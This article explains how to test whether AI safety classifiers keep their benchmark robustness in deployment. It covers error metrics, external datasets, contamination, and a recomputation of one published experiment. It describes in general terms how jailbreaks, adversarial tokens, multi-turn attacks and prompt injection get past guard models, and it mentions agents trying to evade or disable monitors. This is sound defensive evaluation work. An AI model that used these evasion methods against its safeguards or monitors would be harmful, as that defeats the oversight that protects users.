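# Testing whether an AI safety classifier's robustness holds outside the laboratory

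## What a safety classifier is and what a robustness claim says

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or guard model, is a model that labels a piece of text, or an action an AI system is about to take, as allowed or not allowed under a safety policy. It works alongside a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these systems to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that the model answers anyway. The classifier adds a check that is separate from this training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes such classifiers as a long-standing primary layer of defence for the company's own models and for others.

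Developers who claim that a classifier is robust mostly support the claim with benchmark scores, which are results on fixed collections of labelled examples. Once deployed, the classifier processes traffic from real users, some of whom are trying to defeat it. Testing whether the scores hold in deployment requires knowing what the classifier does and exactly what the developer has claimed.

### Inputs, outputs and position

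*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts guardrails by whether they act before the language model runs, while it runs, or after it has answered. An input classifier checks the user's request and can block it before the model runs, while an output classifier checks the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier that gives a new score at every token (a word or a piece of one) as the answer appears, so the system can cut the answer off midway.

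An answer can look innocent by itself. If a user has told the model to call a chemical reagent a "food flavouring", for example, the answer may resemble a recipe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the request.

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to run code, send emails or move files. Agents also need a check before they act, in which the classifier receives a proposed action, such as a command to delete a folder, and returns a verdict. Agents also read web pages, emails and tool results, any of which may contain instructions planted by a stranger. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) counts these prompt injections as malicious inputs, along with jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests and attempts to extract hidden system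 information.

Classifiers also differ in how much context they examine. Wang and colleagues distinguish those that examine single tokens, whole messages or whole sessions. A classifier that receives one message at a time has little chance of flagging a harm that builds up over ten harmless-looking turns, however well it does on single messages.

The simplest output is a label of safe or unsafe, but some classifiers return more. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one that also labels an answer as a refusal or as compliance, assigns any of 14 categories of harm, and identifies the jailbreak strategy in the prompt if it detects one. Fixed rules then combine these outputs, changing the verdict on the answer to safe if the classifier detects a refusal and the verdict on the prompt to unsafe if it detects a jailbreak strategy. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has three grades: safe, controversial and unsafe. A tester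 has to decide whether to treat "controversial" as safe or unsafe before counting errors, since the choice changes both the misses and the false alarms.

A classifier can also get credit for attacks that the model behind it stopped. Wang and colleagues point out that an attack succeeds only if the guardrail lets it through and the model then produces harmful content. They therefore distinguish the share of attacks that pass the guardrail from the share that end in a harmful answer. If the classifier passes a harmful request and the model refuses it, the classifier has still missed it. A developer who reports only the second figure is testing the whole system, which is valid but supports a claim about the system rather than the classifier.

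### The main forms

Many current classifiers are fine-tuned language models, meaning that developers have trained an existing model further on examples labelled safe or unsafe. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents classifiers for Polish, lists well-known families, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard. A language model can also generate the training examples. Sharma and colleagues had one do so from a "constitution", a list of permitted and barred kinds of content that allows explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. OpenAI notes that in the traditional approach of training on labelled examples, the classifier is never given the policy itself and has to infer the rule from similarities among the examples. Where there are few examples, the inferred rule may differ from the written one, and nobody will notice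 until a test covers those cases.

An activation probe is much smaller. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at each of its layers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model on the activations from a middle layer. In the simplest case this is a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers and converts it to a value between 0 and 1. To get one score for many tokens, the probe can average over them, which dilutes a short harmful passage in a long document, or take the highest value, which lets one odd token trigger an alarm. The probe needs almost no extra compute because the language model has already computed the activations. But a developer who replaces the language model has to train and test the probe again.

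A prompted judge is a language model that receives the policy and the content together and returns a verdict. Developers can change its policy by editing text, without retraining the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way and also returns its reasoning. OpenAI fine-tuned it for the job, however, so prompted judges and fine-tuned classifiers overlap. The prompted judges that Kramár and colleagues use return only a yes or no, with no threshold to adjust, so a tester can measure their errors at only one setting.

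Running a large judge on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so developers chain classifiers into a cascade. In Kramár and colleagues' version, a probe settles the cases where its score is very low or very high and passes the uncertain middle to a language model. Cunningham and colleagues use a first stage that needs little compute and send whatever it flags to a larger classifier. Because a flag at that stage leads to a closer look and not to a refusal, the first stage can raise many false alarms, but it must not miss harmful cases, since the larger classifier never receives what it lets through.

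### Counting errors

Most classifiers compute a score, which is higher when the classifier rates a case more strongly as harmful. The threshold is the score above which the classifier flags a case. The table below shows an invented test set of 1,000 items, 400 harmful and 600 harmless, sorted into bands by score. The three columns on the right give the results if the developer sets the threshold at the lower edge of each band.

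| Score | Harmful items | Harmless items | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 240 | 6 | 60% | 1% | 98% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 120 | 24 | 90% | 5% | 92% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 30 | 120 | 97.5% | 25% | 72% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 10 | 450 | 100% | 100% | 40% |

With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags 240 + 120 = 360 of the 400 harmful items. Its recall, the share of harmful items it flags, is 90%, and the other 40 are misses. It also flags 30 of the 600 harmless items, a false-positive rate of 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 360 out of 390, or 92%. The base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, is 40%.

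Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and the best threshold depends on how serious each error is. Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic weighs ten times as much as a miss. With the error rates in the table, that sum is 10 × 0.01 + 0.40 = 0.50 at a threshold of 0.8 and 10 × 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.60 at 0.5, so 0.8 is better. If a false alarm weighed only five times as much, 0.5 would be better. Cunningham and colleagues instead calibrate their thresholds to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Either method is acceptable, but readers need to know the threshold to interpret a recall figure.

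Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, looks like a convenient summary and is a poor one. If *b* is the base rate, then

accuracy = *b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × (1 − false-positive rate).

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier's accuracy on the test set is 93%. If only 20 items in 1,000 are harmful, the same classifier's accuracy rises to 94.9%, but its precision falls from 92% to 27%, because it raises 18 true alarms and 49 false ones. A rule that flags nothing would have an accuracy of 60% on the test set and 98% on the second mix.

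The mix can also change which threshold is more accurate. On the first mix, a threshold of 0.5 is more accurate than 0.8 (93% against 83.4%), but on the second it is less accurate (94.9% against 98.2%). The two are equally accurate at a base rate of about 12%. Benchmarks tend to have a much higher base rate than that (Fomin's is 47% malicious) and live traffic usually has a much lower one, so choosing a threshold by its benchmark accuracy can lower accuracy on live traffic.

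Careful reports prefer recall and the false-positive rate because neither changes with the base rate, but both depend on which harmful and harmless items are in the test set. Suppose that 500 of the 600 harmless items are recipes and homework, with 5 false alarms, and the other 100 are questions about computer security, with 25. The false-positive rate is 5% overall, but 1% on the everyday requests and 25% on the security questions. A company that serves security engineers will get a rate close to 25%. Kramár and colleagues therefore keep separate test sets. One contains ordinary traffic, and others contain "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened.

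AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The table allows 400 × 600 = 240,000 such pairs. Counting ties within a band as half, the harmful item scores higher in 230,670 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.96. AUC is useful for comparing classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold, but a classifier in use already has one. Suppose the items in a second population keep the same order but all score higher, so that an item that would have scored 0.2 now scores 0.5. AUC is still 0.96, but the threshold of 0.5 now produces the errors that 0.2 used to, and the classifier blocks a quarter of the harmless requests.

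*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes a related problem using pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. A classifier may score every harmful request above its own partner but still score some harmless requests above harmful ones from other pairs. No single threshold then separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and lowering the threshold to catch more harmful requests also blocks more legitimate ones.

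### Four things that "robust" can mean

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that the word "robust" is incomplete by itself, because a thing is always robust *to* something. They define a target as robust to a modifier if the target changes by no more than a stated tolerance when the modifier varies within a stated domain. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, adopts this account, with performance after deployment as the target and the mix of inputs in deployment as the modifier. For example, a classifier's recall at a threshold of 0.5 (the target) would be robust to the language of the request (the modifier) if it changed by no more than five percentage points (the tolerance) across English, Spanish and Polish (the domain).

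The definition covers only stability, so a classifier that catches 40% of harmful requests in each of the three languages meets it. Freiesleben and Grote presuppose a model that already performs well under training conditions. A safety classifier may not, so a safety claim needs to specify a minimum level of performance as well as a tolerance.

Developers use the word "robustness" for at least four claims. The most modest is about average performance on a stated population of inputs, such as all requests that reach a particular app in a month. The evidence for or against this claim is a correctly labelled random sample of that population. Benchmark data from elsewhere counts only to the extent that it resembles the population. That resemblance can be lost through distribution shift, which is a difference between the mix of inputs a classifier was built on and the mix it receives later.

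Average recall can be high even when the classifier misses much of the harmful content in one group. Suppose 360 of the 400 harmful items in the table are in English and 40 are in Polish, and the classifier catches 340 of the English items and 20 of the Polish ones. Overall recall is still 90%, but it is 94% in English and 50% in Polish, and anyone who wants to get past the classifier can write in Polish. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts, typically judges a model in such cases by its performance on the worst group rather than its average performance. A claim about the worst group requires separate counts for every group, with enough harmful items in each to measure recall. Such a claim is stronger than one about average recall, because if recall meets a minimum in every group, the average also meets it, however the proportions of the groups change.

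Another kind of claim is that the classifier resists an adaptive attacker, who changes the input in response to what the classifier blocks and keeps whatever works. Recall on a collection of old jailbreaks is therefore not the probability that the next attack will fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) asks for a threat model, a statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The wording of the claim also matters. Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that reliably draw detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous domain. A tester who extracts a single harmful answer has found a miss but has not refuted a claim worded this way. The evidence for resistance to adaptive attack is a record of serious attempts by people or programs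 with stated access, time and incentives. Fomin treats tests against adaptive attack and tests under distribution shift as complementary, and passing one does not remove the need for the other.

The last claim is that performance persists. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers reassess their safeguards regularly, since new jailbreaks appear after release. Performance can also decline without new attacks. Freiesleben and Grote describe how a model's predictions change people's behaviour, as when loan applicants learn to game a credit score. Users blocked by a filter will likewise reword their requests, often for innocent reasons. The developer may also replace the underlying model or revise the policy. Only repeated measurement on fresh data, with the same threshold and labelling method, can test whether performance persists.

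### From a vague claim to a testable one

The AI Security Institute suggests starting from the usage policy to set requirements for the safeguards, and writing down the threat actors and assumptions. For example, if the policy forbids users from carrying out cyber attacks with the model, the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. This is a good first step, but the requirement still doesn't quantify "prevent".

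A hypothetical company runs a chat app in English, Spanish and Polish and advertises its classifier as "robust to jailbreaks". The table gives a version of this claim that someone could show to be false.

| Element | The company's wording | What the company could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Version 3 of its rule against helping people break into accounts or computers without the owner's permission | Relabel an embarrassing miss as allowed |
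| Population | A random sample of all conversations on the public app, in all three languages | Report results on easy English prompts |
| Threshold | 0.5 on version 7 of the classifier, fixed before the test | Lower it to test for misses and raise it to test for false alarms |
| Adversary | Twenty paid outside testers with 40 hours each, who learn of every block but never see a score | Replay published jailbreaks and call the result an attack test |
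| Period | January to June, with a fresh sample every month | Quote January's figure in December |
| Pass mark | Recall of at least 85% overall and 75% in each language; at most 2% false positives; no tester obtains usable answers to more than two of ten set tasks | Decide afterwards that the result was good enough |

Suppose the January sample contains the 400 harmful conversations from the example above (finding that many is a separate problem, since they are rare in traffic). The classifier catches 360 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 87% to 93%, so it meets the overall target. In Polish it catches 20 of 40, and the interval is about 35% to 65%, well below the required 75%. The claim is therefore false, and the company knows which part of it to repair or withdraw. If the sample had included only four Polish conversations and the classifier had caught two, the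 interval would have been roughly 15% to 85%, too wide to tell whether recall in Polish met the target.

The result of the attack test must be worded just as carefully. If all twenty testers fail, the company has learned that twenty people with this access did not succeed in 800 hours of work. The claim does not cover a tester who could see the scores, or one who had a thousand hours and a program to generate variations. The company would have to run another test before making a claim about such a tester.

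## Choosing and building external datasets

An external dataset is test data collected by a different process from the training data and not used to train or tune the classifier. Testers can take such data from user logs, write it themselves or adapt existing prompts, and each source supports a different part of a robustness claim. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests two questions for any safety evaluation: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? Testers should ask both before collecting data, because a badly chosen dataset is hard to repair.

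### Logged conversations

Conversations from real users are the best evidence of how a classifier treats ordinary people. ToxicChat is a labelled collection of prompts that people typed into a public chatbot demo. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who let researchers record them in exchange for free access. Logs like these include typos, pasted homework and requests that benchmark writers are unlikely to think of. They suit claims about average performance, although people who agree to be recorded may not resemble the users of another product, such as a bank's chatbot.

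Harmful requests are rare in logs, so even a large log can give an imprecise estimate of recall. If 1% of 10,000 conversations are harmful, the tester has 100 harmful cases, and a measured recall of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. The way conversations were chosen for labelling can also bias the estimate. If the compilers used an existing classifier to choose them, the labellers never saw the harmful ones it missed, and the measured recall of any similar classifier will be too high.

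A log also stops being external once a developer tunes a classifier on it. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on WildChat, so a low false-positive rate there is no evidence that their classifiers will raise few false alarms elsewhere.

### Prompts written for the test

A tester who needs more harmful cases can write them, and can design them to test one clause of the policy. No classifier can have been trained on these prompts if the tester has kept them private. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, used 145 such prompts in a test of ten classifiers.

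These prompts are limited by one writer's imagination. A security engineer will probably write many requests about malware and few about eating disorders, and recall will depend on how hard the engineer tried to fool the classifier. Private prompts also don't stay private for long, because sending one to a developer-hosted classifier gives the developer a copy. Testers should record who has received each prompt and retire the ones that have circulated.

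XSTest and OR-Bench supply hard negatives, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. They show whether a classifier reacts to alarming words or to the request itself. But their compilers chose these prompts because they are difficult, so the share a classifier flags is not its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. To estimate that rate, a tester also needs to know how common such prompts are. If they make up 2% of an app's harmless traffic, and the classifier flags 20% of them and 0.5% of everything else, the overall false-positive rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or about 0.9%.

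Many products also add retrieved documents to the user's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested this on 1,569 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench's hard subset. Adding documents changed input classifiers' verdicts in about 14% of cases. Harmless Wikipedia pages pushed verdicts towards "safe", which reduced false alarms on harmless requests but also made classifiers miss harmful ones. A developer whose product retrieves documents therefore has to include them in the test, even if the original dataset contains only prompts.

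### Altered copies of known prompts

Testers can also reword prompts whose labels they already know, without changing the request. Bassani and Sanchez (2025) did this with 15 classifiers in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. Any user could make some of their changes, such as typos, disguised keywords, ciphers and veiled expressions. Other changes were attacks that exploited a language model's abilities, for example by asking it to play a role or write code, or that inserted adversarial tokens, which are bits of text chosen to make a model misbehave. Simple changes got past most of the classifiers, and a single adversarial token made them misclassify prompts 44.5% of the time on average.

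This is good evidence that high recall on the original wording doesn't carry over to altered wording. It is weaker evidence about any one product, since an average over 15 classifiers can hide large differences between them. It also covers only the alterations Bassani and Sanchez chose, and an adaptive attacker would invent others.

Altered copies are most informative when paired with their originals, because the tester can compare the verdicts before and after the change. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which presents a dataset built from the safety policies of many domains, reports attack success only on prompts that all five attacked classifiers had flagged before alteration. This separates the effect of the attack from misses that would have happened anyway, but the result is not recall because it excludes those misses. If a classifier flags 80% of the original prompts and the attack defeats it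 on 40% of those, its recall on the altered prompts is roughly 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%.

Copies also make a dataset look bigger than it is. Suppose a tester alters 100 requests in ten ways each. The verdicts on ten copies of one request tend to agree, so the 1,000 prompts carry less information than 1,000 separate requests would. With *m* copies of each request and a correlation of ρ between the verdicts on copies of the same request, the effective sample size is

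total prompts / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182. At a recall of 80%, the margin of error is then about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if all 1,000 examples were independent.

### Other languages

Translation is the cheapest way to get prompts in another language, but translated prompts tend to be tidier than what people type. Polish users, for example, leave out accents, use slang and mix in English words. Translation can also change how harmful a sentence is, for instance if an insult has no equivalent. A Polish test set therefore needs at least some prompts written by Polish speakers, and its results need a separate row in the results table.

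Young cites earlier findings that classifiers consistently do worse on non-English content. He also cites a study of ten languages which found that, in languages with plenty of training data, language models handled plain requests more safely but were more vulnerable to attacks. That study measured the models' refusals, not classifiers' verdicts. A model and its classifier may have learned from different mixes of languages, so the finding can't be used to estimate a classifier's recall, but it is a reason to test plain requests and attacks separately in each language.

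### Conversations, tool calls and specialist subjects

Most benchmarks consist of single prompts. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends testing longer conversations too. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Cybersecurity Dive reports that when Cisco researchers tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off, they succeeded in 34% of single-turn attacks and 88% of attacks spread over several turns. Cisco found that turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn figure to about 43%. These figures are for models. How much a classifier's recall falls over a long conversation has to be measured separately, using a dataset that includes multi-turn conversations.

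The tester needs whole conversations, with a label for the message at which each one becomes harmful. The classifier then receives the conversation up to each message in turn. If the model gives the harmful answer at message six and the classifier first flags the conversation at message nine, that counts as a miss. The tester also needs to run whole harmless conversations this way, because each message is another chance for a false alarm. With a false-positive rate of 1% per message, and if errors were independent, the classifier would interrupt 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18% of harmless 20-message conversations. Errors cluster in certain conversations, so the true share is probably lower, but measuring it requires data on whole conversations.

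Judging an agent's actions takes even more context. A command to delete a folder is fine if the user asked for it and harmful if the instruction came from a stranger's email, so the test item has to include the user's request, the agent's permissions and what its tools returned. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a classifier trained for such cases and tested on ATBench, a collection of agent traces, and on PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench. On eight standard prompt and answer benchmarks, its F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) differed from that of the model it was built on by only 0.35 points on average. The new classifier did better in the more complex settings, but a buyer who looked only at the standard benchmarks would have missed the improvement. Test items can also come from recorded incidents. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal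 safety evaluations*, OpenAI has tested monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors.

In specialist subjects such as biology, the main difficulty is finding people who can tell a routine laboratory question from a dangerous one. Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends pairing measurement specialists with subject experts. The experts should supply harmless questions from their own work as well as harmful ones. Otherwise, a classifier could do well by flagging every mention of a virus. Results from other subjects are a poor substitute. *Poly-Guard* reports that performance differed widely between risk categories. It also reports substantially higher precision than recall across domains, which means the classifiers were more likely to miss harmful content than their precision would suggest.

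### Checking independence

A dataset that is new to the tester can still be contaminated, meaning that test items or close copies of them appear in the classifier's training data. Three checks reduce this risk.

The simplest check of a dataset's independence is to find out who wrote it. Outside writers are better than the developer's own staff, but two teams can still produce similar prompts if both start from the same public list of harmful requests or ask the same language model to generate examples. The tester should therefore trace the seed prompts, the generating model and the labelling instructions as well as the paper's authors.

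If the tester collected the data after the developer stopped training, the developer can't have trained on that file. The relevant date is the later of two cutoffs, one for the underlying language model and one for the safety training on top of it. A company may also change a classifier on its server without notice, so the tester should record the version. Recently collected data can still contain old content, because users paste in jailbreaks that have circulated for years.

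Testers therefore also search for near-duplicates. They usually start by removing differences in capital letters, punctuation and spacing, and looking for exact matches. Next they compare runs of words. For example, "How can I get into my neighbour's email account" and "How can I get into my neighbour's bank account" each contain seven runs of three words. Five of the nine distinct runs appear in both sentences, so their similarity is 5/9, or 0.56. A tester might inspect every pair above 0.5 by hand. This method misses paraphrases such as "Ways to open the inbox of the man next door", which shares no run with either sentence. To find those, testers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

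Jailbreaks complicate the search for duplicates because many consist of a long template wrapped around a short request. Two prompts with the same 300-word template will look like duplicates even if the requests differ, and the same request in two templates will look new. It is better to search for templates and requests separately. A tester who deletes everything that resembles the training data, however, will be left with only odd requests, and the test will no longer represent what users type.

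Outsiders often can't see the training data, but they can still look for signs of memorisation by rewording prompts. Suppose rewording lowers recall from 95% to 70% on public prompts, but only from 80% to 72% on private prompts reworded in the same way. The drop is 17 points larger on the public set, which suggests that the classifier had learned the published wording. This isn't proof, since the public prompts may have contained more obvious keywords before rewording.

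### Young's experiment

Young compared public and new prompts. He tested ten openly available classifiers, from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI and a community project, on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets: JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreaks, and ordinary conversations from OpenAssistant. The other 145 were new. Many presented a request as academic research or corporate security work, and others used emotional pressure or told the model to ignore its instructions. Each classifier received every prompt once, and rules converted its output into "refuse" or "allow".

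Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, a gap of 57.2 percentage points. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 points. Young concludes that contamination may make benchmark scores misleading, and that classifiers should be judged mainly on how well they generalise to new prompts.

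Young also found that two classifiers sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron classifier did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. One of them wrote a fake news article when it was supposed to assess the request for one. Accuracy also depended on the template, meaning the instructions around the prompt. Across seven templates, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, so a test report needs to include the template. Stability across templates is poor evidence of robustness to new requests. Qwen3Guard varied by only one point, which Young takes as a sign that it understands harm and doesn't just match patterns, but it also had the largest gap between public and new prompts.

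### Recomputing the result

Accuracy is the wrong measure for this comparison, because it changes with the base rate. The public set has 500 harmless prompts in 1,300, while the new set has 10 in 145. (The rows of Young's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, but his other tables fit a total of 1,445 with this split.)

Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, which passes almost everything, shows how much the mix of harmful and harmless prompts can affect accuracy. Suppose it catches 22% of harmful prompts and passes 97% of harmless ones, whether or not they are new. Its accuracy would be (800 × 0.22 + 500 × 0.97) / 1,300 = 51% on the public set and (135 × 0.22 + 10 × 0.97) / 145 = 27% on the new one. The mix alone would produce a gap of 24 points, compared with the 26 points Young reports.

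Recall avoids this problem, and Young's tables give enough data to calculate it within a narrow range. Qwen3Guard classified 33.8% of the 145 new prompts correctly, which is 49. Those 49 could include anywhere from none to all ten of the harmless prompts, so it caught 39 to 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29% to 36%. Its recall on all 935 harmful prompts was 82.0%, which is 767. Subtracting the new ones leaves 718 to 728 of the 800 public ones, or 90% to 91%. Young does not report the figures in the last two columns of the table, which are calculated this way.

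| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public (arithmetic) | Recall, new (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
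| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The table leaves out WildGuard-7B because its reported 41.5% does not correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 145, and the community classifier because Young gives no separate figures for it.

Qwen3Guard lost at least 53 points of recall on the new attacks, far more than chance could explain with 135 prompts. Three other classifiers also lost a lot. But the gaps for Llama Guard 3 8B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B have disappeared, so Young's statement that every classifier did substantially worse on new attacks doesn't hold. Llama Guard 3 8B already missed nearly four-fifths of the public harmful prompts, so its recall had little room to fall.

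This also affects which classifier to choose. Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B or Llama Guard 3 1B may be better where new attacks are likely, because their accuracy gaps are small. Both caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, but they misclassified about a third of the harmless prompts, against 9% for Qwen3Guard. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B caught 43% to 50% of the new harmful prompts and misclassified 12% of the harmless ones, which looks like a better trade-off despite its 38-point accuracy gap.

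Some of these errors may come from the test rather than the classifiers. Young writes in one place that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B let through 12.5% of harmful prompts, but his main table implies that it failed to block about 50%. The difference may come from outputs that the rules could not parse as a verdict. A company that parsed the outputs differently could get a different recall.

### Why recall might fall on new prompts

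Contamination is a plausible explanation for Qwen3Guard's better results on public prompts. One of the public jailbreak collections dates from 2022 and 2023, and JailbreakBench from 2024, so developers had time to train on them. But Young acknowledges that his results can't prove contamination. A classifier that has never seen the public prompts will also do better on them if they are easier.

The JailbreakBench prompts are probably easier to detect than the new ones. JailbreakBench contains blunt requests, such as one for a script that hijacks a computer to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, a supposed vendor asks how to get access to a company's database. The writers of the new prompts also expected them to work, which Young lists as a possible source of bias. Classifiers will have low recall on prompts designed to get past them, even without contamination.

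Some of the labels are also disputable. The new prompts labelled harmful include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a customer's request for a late refund because a grandmother has died. The people who labelled the prompts agreed closely with each other, but that doesn't mean the policies behind the ten classifiers forbid such requests. Of the 17 examples Young prints from six of the new categories, at least six contain no request that a typical safety policy would bar.

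Wrong labels could explain a good part of the fall in Qwen3Guard's recall, but probably not all of it. For its true recall on the new prompts to be 90%, only 43 to 54 of the 135 could be harmful, so more than 80 labels would have to be wrong. If a third of the labels were wrong, and Qwen3Guard passed all of those prompts as safe, its recall on the other 90 would be 43% to 54%. The rest of the fall could be due to contamination, difficulty or both, and this experiment can't separate them.

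### Repeating the original collection

An older method helps show whether models do worse on new data because it is new or because it is harder. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two well-known image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models with the best scores on the old images also did best on the new ones, which would be unlikely if researchers had simply tuned their models to the old test images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

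Even a carefully replicated dataset can differ from the original in ways that affect the results. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the accuracy drop on the ImageNet replication to noise in the measure the replication team had used to match image difficulty. After correcting for this noise, they estimated that about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

A tester could apply the method to Young's question by collecting new jailbreaks from the same kinds of forum as the public set, with the same filters and labelling rules. Suppose recall is 90% on the old public prompts, 78% on the new forum prompts and 33% on prompts written to be difficult. Then at most 12 points of the fall come from novelty, and the other 45 come from the harder prompts and their labels. The tester should also run a classifier that is older than both collections. If its recall falls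 by 10 points between the old prompts and the new forum prompts, the new ones are probably harder, and contamination explains little of the 12-point fall. A tester who can train the classifier can also check by holding out whole datasets during training.

### Finding the empty cells

Before running a test, it helps to count the prompts of each kind. The table shows what the hypothetical company with a chat app in English, Spanish and Polish would get if it used Young's prompts as its external dataset.

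| Kind of input | English | Spanish | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts from public datasets | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Newly written harmful prompts | 135 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless prompts from public datasets | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Newly written harmless prompts | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-turn conversations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent tool calls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company claims a recall of at least 75% in each of three languages, and this dataset can't test that claim in two of them. Even in English, it has fewer relevant prompts than it appears to, because the company's policy concerns breaking into accounts and computers, and many of the 935 harmful prompts are about other things. The ten new harmless prompts are nearly useless for measuring false alarms, because a classifier that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of about 26%.

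The company only needs to fill the cells that apply to its app, so it can delete the last row if the app has no tools. For each remaining empty cell, it needs about 72 harmful cases to measure a recall of 75% to within 10 percentage points, or about 290 to measure it to within 5. Covering single prompts and multi-turn conversations in three languages to within 10 points would take 432 harmful cases, plus harmless ones for each cell. A company that can't collect that many cases should limit its claim to the cells it has filled.

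## Deciding what counts as a correct verdict

A low score on an external dataset can mean that the classifier is weak, or that the people who labelled the data followed a different policy. A difference in policy can change the score a lot. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team tested the 8B version of its classifier on seven sets of English prompts in two modes, which differed only in whether the classifier's middle grade, "controversial", counted as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table gives the F1 scores on three of the sets.

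| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

The team attributes this to the Aegis labels following a stricter policy than the labels in the other two sets. A tester who ran only strict mode on OpenAI Moderation would have blamed the classifier for about 12 points that come from this difference in policy.

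The team reports an average of 90.0 over the seven sets, using whichever mode scored better on each. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a rival classifier with only one mode. A company should choose one mode in advance, based on its policy.

### Three definitions of harm

Suppose a user asks, "My ex changed the password on our photo account. How do I get back in?" The hypothetical company's policy forbids helping people break into accounts without the owner's permission, so the right verdict depends on whose account it is. Public datasets would treat the request differently. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists the eight categories in OpenAI Moderation, and *RSafe* (2025) describes ToxicChat's labels. According to *WildGuard* (2024), the BeaverTails labels apply to answers.

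| Dataset | What the label describes | Definition of harm | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | The request | Sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, plus separate categories for sexual content about minors, threatening hate and graphic violence | Harmless, because no category covers access to accounts |
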